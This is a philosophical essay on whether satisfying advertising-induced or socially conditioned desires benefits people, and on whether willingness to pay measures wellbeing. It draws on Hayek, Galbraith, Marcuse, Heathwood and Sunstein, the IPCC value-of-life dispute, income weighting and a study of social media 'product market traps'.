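Hayek's best example is literature. Nobody wanted novels before anyone had written one, and he says his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools set out to give children a taste for literature, and even employ writers to help. If satisfying a want is worthless when producers created the want, then a pupil who loves poetry because of her teachers gains nothing by reading it.

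Books are a counterexample to the claim that goods have no utility if society or advertising produced the desire for them. They are also a counterexample to Galbraith's version, which covers only wants created by the process that satisfies them, because people want books largely as a result of reading other books.

We may approve of teaching children poetry because we think poetry is worth reading, which is an objective theorist's reason, or because we think children who acquire the taste will have more satisfying lives. But it would be odd to defend the lessons by saying that they satisfy the demand for poetry that they create. Galbraith is therefore right that an induced desire isn't by itself evidence that it was worth inducing. A defender of the porcelain owls also needs a further reason, and Hayek's example shows only that there may be one.

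Hayek also accused Galbraith of hinting that producers determine what consumers want, without daring to say so. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if producers could do this, but he argued that each producer competes with all the others and is only one influence among many. He thought the example of other consumers was much more powerful than any seller's efforts.

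A seller can influence people a good deal without determining what any of them wants. Rival advertisers can also reinforce each other's influence. Two car makers pull buyers in opposite directions when the choice is between their cars, but both make owning a car more attractive than taking the bus. Hayek's point about competition therefore answers the fear that one company will control us better than it answers Galbraith's worry about production as a whole.

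Galbraith argues less convincingly that induced wants aren't urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. Hayek recalls a type of European who went hungry to dress respectably. He uses the example to show that people who spend unwisely may still have important unsatisfied needs, but it also shows that a learned want can be stronger than hunger.

### How many new wants does advertising create?

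Galbraith's main evidence for the power of advertising is how much firms spend on it. This spending shows that firms expect to gain, but they could gain without creating new wants. If two soap makers each spend a million dollars trying to take the other's customers, their combined sales may not change.

Experiments suggest that advertising often has little effect even on sales of the brand that pays for it. In *How T.V. Advertising Works*, Lodish and colleagues (1995) analysed 389 tests in which matched groups of American households received different television advertising. Spending more on a brand's advertising relative to its competitors didn't generally increase its sales. In *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015) report that eBay's sales hardly changed on average when it stopped paying for search-engine advertisements in some randomly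 chosen areas. The advertisements did influence new and infrequent customers, perhaps by giving them information that regular customers already had.

Even when advertising increases a brand's sales, the brand may only have taken buyers from its rivals. To find out whether an advertisement makes people want a *kind* of thing, researchers have to look at products it doesn't promote. In *Priming Effects of Television Food Advertising on Eating Behavior*, Harris, Bargh and Brownell (2009) showed children a cartoon with advertisements either for food or for other things, and gave them a snack that none of the advertisements mentioned. The children who saw the food advertisements ate 45% more of the snack than the other children did. Boyland and colleagues (2016) combined experiments of this type in *Advertising as a Cue to Consume* and found a moderate effect on how much children ate but no effect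 on adults.

Sahni (2016), in *Advertising Spillovers*, found a similar pattern in field experiments on a restaurant-search website, where advertising one restaurant could also bring enquiries to its competitors. So advertising sometimes increases demand for a whole category, but this needn't mean that it has created a new intrinsic desire. The children presumably liked snacks already, and someone who rings a Thai restaurant after seeing an advertisement for a different one may have been hungry and unsure where to eat. An advertisement can also lead a depressed man who has wanted to feel better for years to ask his doctor about treatment. On the simple theory, he has found a means to something he already wanted.

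The experiments therefore give little support to the idea that advertisers can make adults want whatever the advertisers choose. But they don't rule out a larger influence that builds up over decades, because most of them last only weeks or months and compare people who see more advertising for something with people who see less, when both groups have grown up surrounded by advertising.

There is some evidence about the larger influence, but it doesn't come from experiments. Michel, Sovinsky, Proto and colleagues (2019), in *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction*, found that life satisfaction in European countries tended to fall after spending on advertising rose. We would expect this if advertising frustrated more desires than it helped satisfy. But something else in those economies might have caused the fall, or people might have begun to judge the same lives by a higher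 standard.

### True and false needs

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse argues in *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) that debates about the power of the media miss the point, because society has already conditioned people before they switch on a television. He agrees with Hayek that society conditions all human needs "beyond the biological level", so he can't object to a need merely because society produced it.

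Marcuse objects to what he calls false needs, which particular social interests impose on people to repress them, and which perpetuate "toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice". He thinks these include most of our needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest. He says they are still false even though satisfying them may be very pleasant and people may come to identify with them completely. In his view, only the vital needs for food, clothing and housing, at the level a society can attain, have an unqualified claim to satisfaction.

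Suppose a man works sixty hours a week at a job he dislikes to pay for a car that impresses his colleagues, and they work just as hard for the same reason. He loves the car, but Marcuse would call his happiness "euphoria in unhappiness". On Marcuse's account, the man's need for the car is false if it serves the interests of those who profit from his labour and helps to keep everyone working longer than necessary.

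Much of this is a criticism of what the need does to society, and a desire theorist can accept it. The car may benefit the man and still be part of a system that is bad for people in general. It may also be bad for him overall, if he would rather have had the evenings with his children. Marcuse disagrees with desire theorists only if he thinks the man's satisfaction is worth less to the man himself because of the need's origin and function. The phrase about euphoria suggests he thinks this, but his definition of false needs gives no reason to agree.

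Marcuse finds it hard to say who could decide which needs are false, and asks, "What tribunal can possibly claim the authority of decision?" He answers that individuals must ultimately decide for themselves, but only once they are free to give their own answer. As long as they are manipulated and indoctrinated, we can't treat their answers as their own, yet he also says that nobody else has a right to decide for them.

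This leaves nobody who can draw the distinction now, but Marcuse draws it anyway. If the man with the car says he has thought about it and really does want the car, Marcuse can reply that a thoroughly indoctrinated person would say the same. Someone could dismiss Marcuse's own wish for liberation just as easily. Marcuse admits that liberation would replace one kind of conditioning with another, so he needs a way to tell good conditioning from bad that doesn't depend on whether he likes the results.

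We can run a more limited test without a tribunal. The man could take three months off work, use the bus, and see whether he misses the car. If he doesn't, he has learned something about his desire by comparing his new circumstances with his old ones. This wouldn't satisfy Marcuse, since the man's upbringing would still influence what he wants, but no test could free him from that.

### The gadget from the infomercial

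Heathwood's defence of the simple theory includes a case that seems to fit Galbraith's argument. Heathwood imagines staying up late watching infomercials until he wants nothing more than a Flowbee, a haircutting device that attaches to a vacuum cleaner. He has this "artificially aroused" desire only because of the marketing, so satisfying it may not seem to benefit him.

Getting a product we want only because of advertising often does us no good, and the simple desire-satisfaction theory implies this too. Heathwood thinks that if someone wants a Flowbee merely because of clever marketing, the desire will probably be gone soon after the device arrives. The Flowbee is then one of Sidgwick's "Dead Sea apples", things that disappoint us once we get them. It does the buyer no good because, on Heathwood's theory, he benefits only if he still wants it when he has it.

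In other cases, the buyer is pleased with the device but has gone over his budget to buy it. If he could have spent the money on a trip with his brother, which he wanted more, the purchase is bad for him overall, like the thirsty man's drink from the polluted river.

That leaves the buyer who can afford the device, is glad when it comes and stays glad. Heathwood accepts that he is better off for having it. He says a desire isn't defective just because we object to the process that produced it, and that this is the right, anti-paternalist answer.

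I find this convincing for the Flowbee, but Heathwood offers no evidence that induced desires usually fade so quickly. The experiments on advertising don't help, because they mostly measure what people buy rather than whether they are still pleased with it a year later.

The simple theory has another reply, which Heathwood doesn't use here. Many advertisements attach a product to something people already want. If a lonely man buys an aftershave because an advertisement convinced him that women would love him for it, he wants the aftershave only as a means to being loved, so buying it does him no good unless it works. This reply is weaker if we count everything a person finds attractive, as Heathwood is now inclined to, because the man may find the bottle itself appealing for as long as he believes the aftershave will work.

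### Can a desire be inauthentic?

Some people will still feel that the contented buyer doesn't *really* want his Flowbee. Heathwood considers this thought about both marketing and brainwashing. He argues that calling a desire inauthentic, or contrary to someone's true self, can only mean that it conflicts with many of her other desires. Satisfying it may then frustrate those other desires, and the simple theory can already explain why that would be bad for her.

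But Heathwood's definition gives the wrong answer when the brainwashing is thorough. Suppose a cult recruits a man and, over two years, replaces nearly everything he used to care about. His one remaining old desire is to phone his mother, which the cult forbids and which conflicts with almost everything else he now wants. The definition classes this desire as inauthentic. Most people would call it authentic, and it is easy to understand what they would mean.

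A desire that conflicts with a person's other desires is not always less their own. A gay man who married a woman to please his family and church may find that his attraction to men conflicts with most of his other desires. Many people in his position have concluded that their attraction was authentic and that the rest of their lives had to change.

Heathwood is wrong to say that inauthenticity can only mean conflict, because when we call a desire inauthentic we sometimes mean how the person got it, or what she would think of it if she knew how she got it. But he could accept this and still ask why satisfying an inauthentic desire should do a person less good.

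Much of what is wrong in the cult case has nothing to do with whether the man's desires are authentic. We can compare his life with the one he would have had, as we did with the woman who couldn't go to school. If the cult works him hard and cuts him off from everyone he loved, he has probably lost a great deal. The simple theory gives a troubling answer only if his desires are satisfied as fully in the cult as they would have been in his old life. It then implies that he has lost nothing, and anyone who finds that unbelievable needs a theory on which a desire's history matters.

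### Accounts that look at a desire's history

John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) offers one way to judge a desire by how it was formed. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist the process that gave it to her, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it, provided nothing was interfering with her ability to reflect. Christman was explaining autonomy, but a desire theorist could count only desires that pass his test. Sumner similarly requires that people's verdicts on their lives be free from manipulation.

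The test seems to sort many cases correctly. The recruit would probably have resisted if he had understood at the start what the cult was doing. A pupil who realises that her teacher is trying to interest her in poetry may not mind. But the test wrongly excludes some desires. Amy, Breakey's tennis player, resisted her training as a child, yet her love of the game as an adult surely counts.

Informed-desire theories appeal to what a person would want in some ideal condition. In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), the philosopher Connie Rosati asks why the person should care about that, and suggests a different kind of check. On her proposal, the ideal condition is relevant only if the person, when in an ordinary good state for thinking, would care about what they would want in it. Being in such a state means at least that they are calm, reasoning properly and not drugged or hypnotised.

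Rosati's check concerns imaginary conditions, but we can apply it to real influences. A woman thinking calmly about her future might care a good deal about what she would want after a year of reading novels, but she probably wouldn't care what she would want after a year of infomercials. Rosati's later essay, *Preference-Formation and Personal Good* (2006), suggests why the difference matters. An autonomous person has more desires than she can satisfy in one life, so she has to work out which to develop. Somebody who gives her new desires without involving her judgement is doing part of that work for her.

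Richard Arneson once argued, in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare* (1989), that the preferences that count are those a person would have after thorough deliberation, in a calm mood, with full relevant information and no errors of reasoning. On this view, a suspicious history is a reason to check whether a desire would survive such deliberation, but a desire that would survive counts no less because of its history.

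Arneson also saw that it may be too late to correct a preference. He distinguished what someone would prefer if deliberation could change her preferences without effort or expense from what she would prefer given how much she would resist, how much effort or expense it would take to educate her out of that resistance, and how likely anyone was to try. Suppose the woman who collects porcelain owls is now seventy. If she had thought hard about it at twenty, she would have taken up the cello. But the lessons would take years and she would hate them, so the owls are now better for her. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to dismiss an induced desire that somebody has had for fifty years.

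Arneson later favoured an objective theory, on which acquiring a taste can benefit us by leading us to things that are good whether or not we want them. His *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006) discusses which desires we should try to form. Desire theories seem to recommend forming whichever desires are easiest to satisfy, as Forrester complains. An objective theorist can say that the cello was better to want than the owls, however either desire began.

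To see whether a desire's history matters in itself, we have to hold everything else fixed. Suppose two men collect owls with equal enthusiasm for thirty years. One picked up the habit from a friend, and the other from an advertisement designed to exploit his loneliness. Their collections satisfy them equally, and the rest of their lives are the same. The second man has a complaint against the advertiser that the first doesn't have against his friend, but it is hard to believe that his owls have done him less good. If we feel differently about the man in the cult, that may be because we find it hard to imagine that he has lost nothing else.

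### Education or manipulation?

Even if a desire's history doesn't affect how much good comes from satisfying it, we still need to distinguish education from manipulation, because the difference affects how we should treat people and what their desires are evidence of. Hayek's argument relies on the similarity between a poetry teacher and an advertiser, who both create desires for something that they or their employers supply.

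Motives don't separate acceptable influence from manipulation very well. Publishers profit when schools teach Jane Austen, and a mother who tells her son that sweets will make his teeth fall out tonight is manipulating him for his own good. A more useful test is whether the influence would still work if the person understood it. A pupil can know how her teacher got her interested in poetry and still love it.

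Some advertising would fail this test. *What's Advertising Content Worth?* (Bertrand and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which a South African lender sent former customers letters that varied at random. Including a photograph of an attractive woman increased demand for loans by about as much as cutting the interest rate by a quarter. The photograph gave no information about the loan, so a man who discovered that it had led him to borrow would have good reason to reconsider. He would have no such reason if he discovered that a lower rate had persuaded him.

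The test can't be the whole answer, because people may still want something after learning that they were manipulated into wanting it. The collector, for example, may buy another owl even after he discovers why the owl advertisement worked on him.

Good teaching also makes people better at judging what they have been taught to want. Someone who learns to read poetry can use that skill to decide that her teacher's favourite poet is overrated. An advertisement for owls doesn't usually help anyone tell a good owl from a bad one, let alone decide whether to collect them. Some advertisements do help people judge a product, such as one that lists a camera's features honestly and lets readers compare it with others. And a school that taught girls to find study unfeminine, and punished them for arguing, would be manipulating them even if it called this education.

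This matters most with children, who can't yet judge which influences to accept. Somebody has to shape what they want before they can consent, and we can't rely on their later approval, because the graduates of a successful cult would approve too. A better sign is whether some of them later reject what they were taught, and can do so without being cut off or punished. Many of the pupils in Hayek's example will grow up to dislike poetry, which makes the enthusiasm of the others much better evidence that poetry suits them.

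## Does the price people will pay show how much they benefit?

A government deciding whether to build a park or ban a pesticide has to judge the effects on thousands of people it will never meet. Its economists usually start from what those people would pay for the park or the ban. Pigou treated prices as indirect evidence of welfare, and later economists extended the method to things nobody sells, such as clean air or a lower risk of dying.

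### How preferences become money

A person's willingness to pay for something is the most money she would give up to get it. Economists can infer it from what people do, for example by comparing the prices of similar houses on quiet and noisy streets, or they can ask people in a survey. Fleurbaey (2008), in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach*, defines it with an equation:

u(m′ − w, z′) = u(m, z)

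Here m is the person's income, z is everything else that matters to her, such as prices and air quality, and u represents her preferences over combinations of the two. Primes mark the values after some change. Her willingness to pay for the change is w, the sum that, if she paid it after the change, would leave her in a situation she likes exactly as much as the original one. If the change is bad for her, w is negative, and its size is the compensation she would require.

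Under traditional cost-benefit analysis, a change should go ahead if the sum of everyone's w is above zero. Suppose a town could replace a road with a park. A thousand residents would each pay up to $30 for the park, twenty shopkeepers would each require $1,000 to make up for lost trade, and the work would cost $5,000. The total is $30,000 − $20,000 − $5,000 = $5,000, so by this test the town should build the park.

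The usual rationale, from the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, is that if the total is positive, the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still be better off. But the test doesn't require them to do so, and the shopkeepers may get nothing. *Accounting for subsistence needs in non-market valuation* (Champonnois and Chanel, 2021) explains that cost-benefit analysis was originally meant to deal with efficiency, and the tax system with distribution. Critics soon pointed out that nothing guarantees the transfers will take place.

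### A medicine and a luxury

Suppose that a person's wellbeing is the natural logarithm of her income, plus the wellbeing she gets from particular goods. Then a 1% rise in income does everyone about the same amount of good, so an extra dollar does twenty times as much good for someone with $10,000 a year as for someone with $200,000.

A woman with $10,000 would gain 0.05 units of wellbeing from a medicine. The most she would pay is the sum whose loss would cost her exactly 0.05 units:

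10,000 × (1 − e^−0.05) ≈ $488

A man with $200,000 would gain 0.005 units from a second wine fridge. His highest bid is:

200,000 × (1 − e^−0.005) ≈ $998

The medicine would do ten times as much good as the fridge, but the bid for it is less than half as large. If the two cost the same and a government could provide only one, going by willingness to pay would lead it to choose the fridge. Both people accurately stated what the item was worth to them in money, but a given sum matters much less to the man.

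The example assumes that we can compare benefits between people, so that her 0.05 and his 0.005 are amounts on one scale. Many economists have doubted that we can. If they are right, we can't say whether the medicine or the fridge does more good. Adding up dollars doesn't avoid the comparison, because treating the total as a measure of overall benefit assumes, implausibly, that a dollar does the same amount of good to everyone.

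Income also makes the result depend on who has the good first. Suppose the medicine is worth 2 units to the woman, because she will be very ill without it. She could offer at most $8,647 for it, but if she already had it, she would refuse to sell for less than $63,891, since her selling price isn't limited by how much money she has. Now suppose the man wants the same dose for a minor complaint, and it is worth 0.1 units to him. He would pay up to $19,033 to get it and would accept no less than $21,034 to give it up. Judged by these prices, the dose should stay with whoever already has it, because neither would offer enough to buy it from the other, even though the good it would do each of them doesn't depend on who has it first.

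### The price of a life

These problems caused a diplomatic dispute in 1995, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, was preparing its second major report. One chapter put a monetary value on the damage from global warming, including deaths.

Economists usually value deaths by what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying. The IPCC's *The Use of Average Damages*, from its 2001 report, gives an example. If each of 100,000 people would pay $10 to lower their risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $1 million for a measure that saves one life on average. Economists call the $1 million the value of a statistical life. Since poorer people can pay less, the figure tends to be lower in poorer countries.

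The journalist Fred Pearce (1995), in *Global row over value of human life*, reported that the chapter's values ranged from $1.5 million for people in the richest countries to $100,000 in poorer ones, a ratio of fifteen to one. *Ten-to-One Against Costing People's Lives for Climate Change* reports another set of figures from the time, in which the economist Samuel Fankhauser used $1.5 million for industrialised countries, $300,000 for Russia and $150,000 for China and Africa, a ratio of ten to one between the highest and lowest.

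India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, called the calculations "absurd and discriminatory". At a meeting in Geneva in late July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed a summary of the work and asked for one value of life for everybody, preferably the higher one. David Pearce, an economist at University College London and one of the chapter's authors, refused to revise it and called the dispute a matter of "scientific correctness versus political correctness". After months of argument, the panel amended the summary for policymakers but left the chapter's treatment of the value of life unchanged.

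David Pearce was right that people in poor countries would pay less to avoid a risk, and an estimate of what people would pay would be false if it showed anything else. He accepted that a common value for all countries might be legitimate but said that the panel hadn't asked for one. It is a mistake, though, to treat these sums as a measure of how bad the deaths are, and adding them into a total of worldwide damage encourages readers to make it.

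He also said that averaging the values would make little difference to the conclusions. Whether that is true depends on where people die. Suppose warming kills 95,000 people in poor countries and 5,000 in rich ones, a hypothetical split from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. At the 1995 values, the deaths are valued at 95,000 × $100,000 + 5,000 × $1.5 million = $17 billion. At a uniform $1 million, roughly the world average that the IPCC cited in 2001, they are valued at $100 billion. The difference could have affected policy. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group that campaigned against the chapter, said the chapter's estimates were 1.5 to 2% of world output for the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide and more than 2% for the cost of preventing it. A modest increase in the value assigned to the deaths could reverse that comparison. David Pearce denied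 that the work was a case for inaction and said he had often called for action himself.

The figures are also less reliable than the dispute suggested. *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare* (Sunstein, 2007) reproduces estimates of the value of a statistical life from several countries, in 2000 dollars. They range from $0.2–0.9 million in Taiwan to $19.9 million in the United Kingdom. India's estimate, $1.2–1.5 million, is higher than those for Taiwan and South Korea, which were much richer. A later study of road safety in Delhi put the value at only $150,000. Income can't explain such a large gap between two estimates for the same country, so much of the variation must come from the methods and risks that researchers chose.

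A small survey by Sunstein shows how hard it is to turn people's answers into a value of life. He asked about thirty-five students at Harvard Law School what they would pay each year to reduce a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water from one in 500,000 to one in 600,000. The median answer was $50. Sunstein converts this into $5 million a life by treating the change as a reduction of one in 100,000, but the difference between the two risks is only one in 3 million, so the same answers imply $150 million a life. The students may well have misjudged the difference too. When he asked a similar group what they would have to be paid to accept the opposite change, the median was $100.

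### When price is a good guide

Sunstein thinks willingness to pay matters only because of its connection to welfare. He thinks the connection is good when the people who benefit pay all or most of the cost and are well informed.

For example, suppose the medicine costs $600 and a well-meaning government makes the woman on $10,000 buy it. She gains 0.05 units from the medicine and loses 0.062 from paying, so she ends up worse off, even though the medicine is very good for her. Her bid of $488 correctly showed that she shouldn't buy it at that price. For the same reason, Sunstein argues that India's government shouldn't apply an American value of life to its own workplaces if Indian workers will end up paying for the protection. They would get more safety than they want at that price and have less to spend on food.

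Now suppose the man on $200,000 pays the $600 instead. He loses 0.003 units and she gains 0.05, a net gain of 0.047. The plan still fails a cost-benefit test, because the most she would pay is $488, which is less than his $600. Sunstein has a similar case in which a poor, disabled woman would pay only $20 for a change to her workplace that would let her work, and the change would cost her employer $150. He also compares two programmes that each cost $600 and remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death from each of fifty people. The people in the first programme are Indian and would pay $20 each, while those in the second are wealthy and French and would pay $350 each. Measured by willingness to pay, the benefits are $1,000 and $17,500, though the programmes prevent the same number of deaths.

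It can be hard to tell who pays for a regulation. When American states made employers insure their workers against injury, the wages of non-union workers fell by almost exactly the value of the insurance, so those workers paid for it themselves. Under California's air pollution rules, by contrast, buyers of new cars paid between $1,000 and $2,000 for cleaner equipment, while the poorest neighbourhoods got the biggest improvements in air quality. Sunstein argues that comparing dollar amounts wouldn't settle whether the benefits there outweighed the costs, though he doesn't claim to have shown that they did.

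Many economists would reply that the rich man should give the woman cash. In the medicine example this is a strong reply, because if he gives her $600 and she keeps it, she gains 0.058 units, which is more than the medicine would give her. Sunstein agrees that redistribution through taxes is the best response, but points out that politics often blocks it and that it may be impossible between countries. If the realistic choice is between giving her the medicine and giving her nothing, she should still get the medicine, even though cash would be better.

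Sunstein's second condition fails for a different reason. He describes a rich New Yorker who would pay a million dollars for a summer home in Aspen, where she would rarely go and would miss her friends, and a poor woman who won't pay $600 for health insurance that would greatly improve her life. Both mispredict how they will feel, and adjusting their bids for income would not correct these mistakes. Officials can make the same mistakes on other people's behalf. Sunstein accepts that planners may not be in a good position to know when a choice will turn out badly.

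### Correcting for income

The most common repair is to multiply each person's willingness to pay by a weight that is larger for poorer people. One version, which Champonnois and Chanel trace to a 1999 paper by Donaldson, sets the weight like this:

weight = (average income ÷ own income)^η

The exponent η, the Greek letter eta, controls how quickly the value of a dollar falls as income rises. If average income is $50,000, the bids for the medicine and the fridge come out as follows:

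| η | Weighted bid for the medicine | Weighted bid for the fridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | $488 | $998 |
| 0.5 | $1,091 | $499 |
| 1 | $2,440 | $250 |
| 2 | $12,200 | $62 |

With η = 1, the medicine scores about ten times as much as the fridge, which matches the real ratio of benefits. They match because we assumed that wellbeing is the logarithm of income, and η = 1 is the exponent that fits this assumption. The IPCC's 2001 report says that using an average value of life for every country is equivalent to weighting with an exponent of one. But if the value of money falls faster or more slowly than the logarithm implies, another row of the table is correct, and analysts have to choose which exponent to use.

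Champonnois and Chanel report that there is no consensus on how to set these weights, which often combine an estimate of how much good a dollar does for people with different incomes and a judgment about how much extra priority, if any, society should give to those who are worse off. Economists who agree on the estimate can still choose different weights because they disagree about the priority. Fleurbaey complains that practitioners often just use the inverse of income and leave the basis for comparing people "in the dark".

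Weights that depend only on income also leave out other differences between people. Suppose two women each have an income of $30,000, and one has to spend $12,000 on a carer. An extra dollar probably does more for her than for the other woman, but it gets the same weight for both. On a desire theory, the value of a dollar also depends on what a person wants, so it may be low for a contented monk with almost no income. The weights can still be right on average, which may be good enough for a decision about a whole city's air quality.

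### Allowing for subsistence

Champonnois and Chanel propose a smaller correction, which starts from the fact that people have to buy food and shelter before they can offer anything for a cleaner river. They estimate what a person would bid if she could treat her whole income as available. Her actual bid is multiplied up by this factor:

(income ÷ (income − subsistence cost))^(1 − θ)

The exponent depends on θ, which measures how easily people can substitute ordinary goods for the good being valued. Champonnois and Chanel collected 28 estimates of θ for environmental goods, which averaged 0.48. For France, they put the cost of subsistence at €7,200 a year. If a French woman with €10,000 a year bids €50 for a cleaner river, the adjustment multiplies her bid by about 1.94, to €97. If a woman with €100,000 a year makes the same bid, the adjustment raises it to only €52.

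In their simulations, the correction sometimes changes which of two projects ranks higher. This happens when rich and poor people want different projects, and leaving out the correction always favours the project that the rich prefer. Champonnois and Chanel call this bias a "plutocratic partiality".

The correction needs little data and no view about how much priority to give the poor. But for the same reason, it leaves most of the income problem in place. The adjusted bid is what a person would offer if her whole income were free to spend, and a rich person's whole income is still larger than a poor person's. Champonnois and Chanel accept this and say that analysts can apply income weights afterwards. The method also can't correct the bids of the very poorest. In their model, somebody whose income only just covers subsistence bids nothing for a cleaner river, so multiplying that bid by any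 factor still gives zero.

### Equivalent income

Fleurbaey and others have a more ambitious proposal, which uses willingness to pay to compare people's situations instead of adding it up. Da Costa, Decancq and colleagues (2024), in *Preference elicitation methods and equivalent income*, define a person's equivalent income as the income that would be just as good for her as her actual situation, by her own preferences, if everything else in her life were at a reference level such as perfect health:

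equivalent income = actual income − willingness to pay to reach the reference level

A man with severe asthma who earns $30,000 and would give up $9,000 a year to be healthy has an equivalent income of $21,000. A healthy man who earns $25,000 has an equivalent income of $25,000, so this measure implies that he is better off than the man with asthma, although he earns less.

The method also applies to the medicine and the fridge. If the reference level is having the good in question, the medicine raises the woman's equivalent income from $9,512 to $10,000, and the fridge raises the man's from $199,002 to $200,000. We can now see that the woman is very poor and give her gain more weight for that reason.

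Fleurbaey discusses several objections to equivalent income. It depends only on how a person ranks situations, so two people with the same ranking and circumstances get the same score even if one is ecstatic and the other miserable. A desire theorist who thinks the strength of desire matters should find this troubling. The measure can also rank one person below another who has less of everything. Suppose a woman earns $22,000, has mild arthritis and would pay $8,000 to be rid of it because she loves to play the violin. Her neighbour earns $20,000, has worse arthritis and would pay only $1,000. The violinist's equivalent income is $14,000 and her neighbour's is $19,000. A desire theorist may be happy with that result, since the violinist's illness frustrates a stronger desire.

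The choice of reference level also affects the results, and Da Costa and colleagues treat it as an ethical question that data can't settle. They also think equivalent income has the advantage of avoiding the drift in life-satisfaction scores that occurs as people get used to their circumstances. It does avoid this drift when people change only how they use the scale, but when adaptation changes what people want, it distorts equivalent income as it does the other measures. If the man with asthma has lost interest in everything he can't do, he may say he would give up only $500 to be healthy, which would raise his equivalent income to $29,500.

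### Preferences as evidence

In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson defend the use of preferences as evidence of wellbeing without accepting a desire theory. They argue that satisfying someone's preferences can't be what makes her well off, because she may prefer something for other people's sake or because she has false beliefs. But her preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for her when she is concerned with her own interests and is a reasonably good judge of what will serve them. Hausman and McPherson conclude that welfare economics doesn't depend on any philosophical theory of wellbeing.

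This view is attractive because it explains why we should trust some choices more than others. A woman buying shoes for herself, in a size she has worn for years, is trying to benefit herself and is a good judge of what will do so. Someone who gives blood isn't trying to benefit himself, so his choice tells us little about his own welfare, and the New Yorker buying a house in Aspen is a poor judge of what she will enjoy. Hausman (2012) goes further in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, arguing that satisfying even informed and rational preferences doesn't constitute wellbeing. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues the opposite, but both sides can agree that preferences are often good evidence of welfare.

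Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that this strategy doesn't yet fully solve the problem. One difficulty is that how we check whether the evidence is reliable will depend on what we think wellbeing is. Suppose a man chooses a demanding job that makes him anxious but lets him achieve a great deal. A hedonist will count the choice as a mistake, but an objective theorist who considers achievement part of wellbeing may count it as a good one. To know how often people judge their own interests well, we have to decide which theorist is right, or at least consider only choices that both would assess the same way.

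There may be many such choices. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective theorists would nearly all agree that being free of malaria is good for a person, so they could agree that her willingness to pay for a mosquito net is evidence that it benefits her. Hausman and McPherson's approach works best for goods like mosquito nets.

But it doesn't solve the income problem. The woman who bids $488 for the medicine and the man who bids $998 for the fridge may both be self-interested and excellent judges of their own interests. Her bid is good evidence that the medicine is worth more to her than $400, and his that the fridge is worth more to him than $900. Neither bid is evidence that the fridge does him more good than the medicine does her. To conclude that, we would have to know what money is worth to each of them.

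### Paying to leave and paying to abolish

Even if everyone had the same income and judged their own interests well, the price they would pay for a product might not show how much they benefit from it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this with TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (*American Economic Review*, December 2025). They suspected that many people use these platforms mainly because everyone else does, and would prefer that nobody used them.

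Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024, working paper) recruited students from colleges across the United States in the summer of 2023. The main samples contained 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users and, for comparison, 272 users of map apps such as Google Maps. Each student made a series of choices between keeping an account and receiving money, which narrowed down how much the account was worth to them.

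Students first said how much they would need to be paid to leave the platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. A computer would draw an offer at random, and a student selected by the researchers would get that offer if it was at least as high as the sum she had asked for. Her answer affected whether she took part but not how much she received, so she had no reason to exaggerate. On average, TikTok users required $55 and Instagram users $47. Economists would normally treat these sums as the benefit people get from the product.

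The students then imagined that the researchers had asked all the other participating students at their university to leave too, in return for money. They required less money to leave TikTok ($39) and Instagram ($37) if most of their fellow students were gone.

Finally, the students chose whether every participating student at their university, themselves included, would leave the platform for four weeks or everyone would stay. To have everyone leave, TikTok users were willing on average to turn down $24 that they could have had for keeping things as they were, and Instagram users $6. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's presence on their campus.

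It may seem inconsistent to demand $55 to leave TikTok and also to pay $24 to get rid of it. But the two sums answer different questions. If we set the value of a campus where no participating student uses the platform at zero, the averages fit together like this:

| Who uses the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0 |
| Almost nobody except the student | +$39 | +$37 |
| Everybody, including the student | −$24 | −$6 |
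| Everybody except the student | −$79 | −$53 |

The last row comes from subtraction. A TikTok user who is at −24 when everyone uses it, and who would need $55 to be the only one to leave, must expect to be at −24 − 55 = −79 if she leaves without being paid. She uses TikTok because −24 is better than −79. Her $55 correctly measures how much worse off she would be if she left alone, but TikTok's existence has put her in that position.

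Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. They asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they stayed. Among these users, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mentioned a fear of missing out or something similar. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction. People who didn't use TikTok had even more reason to want it gone, and would have given up $65 on average to have the others leave.

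By contrast, users of map apps valued having them on campus as well as having them personally, and only 5% would have preferred a world without them. This suggests that the students' answers about social media didn't just reflect a dislike of technology or the wording of the questions. Map apps did lose some value when the question changed from one student leaving to everyone leaving, so dislike of big companies or of seeing other people on their phones may explain part of the fall for social media. But the fall was significantly larger for Instagram than for map apps.

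The experiment has important limits. The researchers had said they would carry out the large-scale version if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, but they never recruited enough, so no campus switched anything off. Students in the Instagram and map groups thought on average that there was about a 45% chance it would happen, which gave them some reason to take the choice seriously, but they were guessing about an experience they had never had. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have come close to deception.

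The sample was also unusual. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part after learning that they would have to share their account names. Among the Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% in the main sample, so the experiment probably exaggerates how many students feel trapped. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) accept that college students don't represent all users, but they expect the effect to exist in other groups to some degree.

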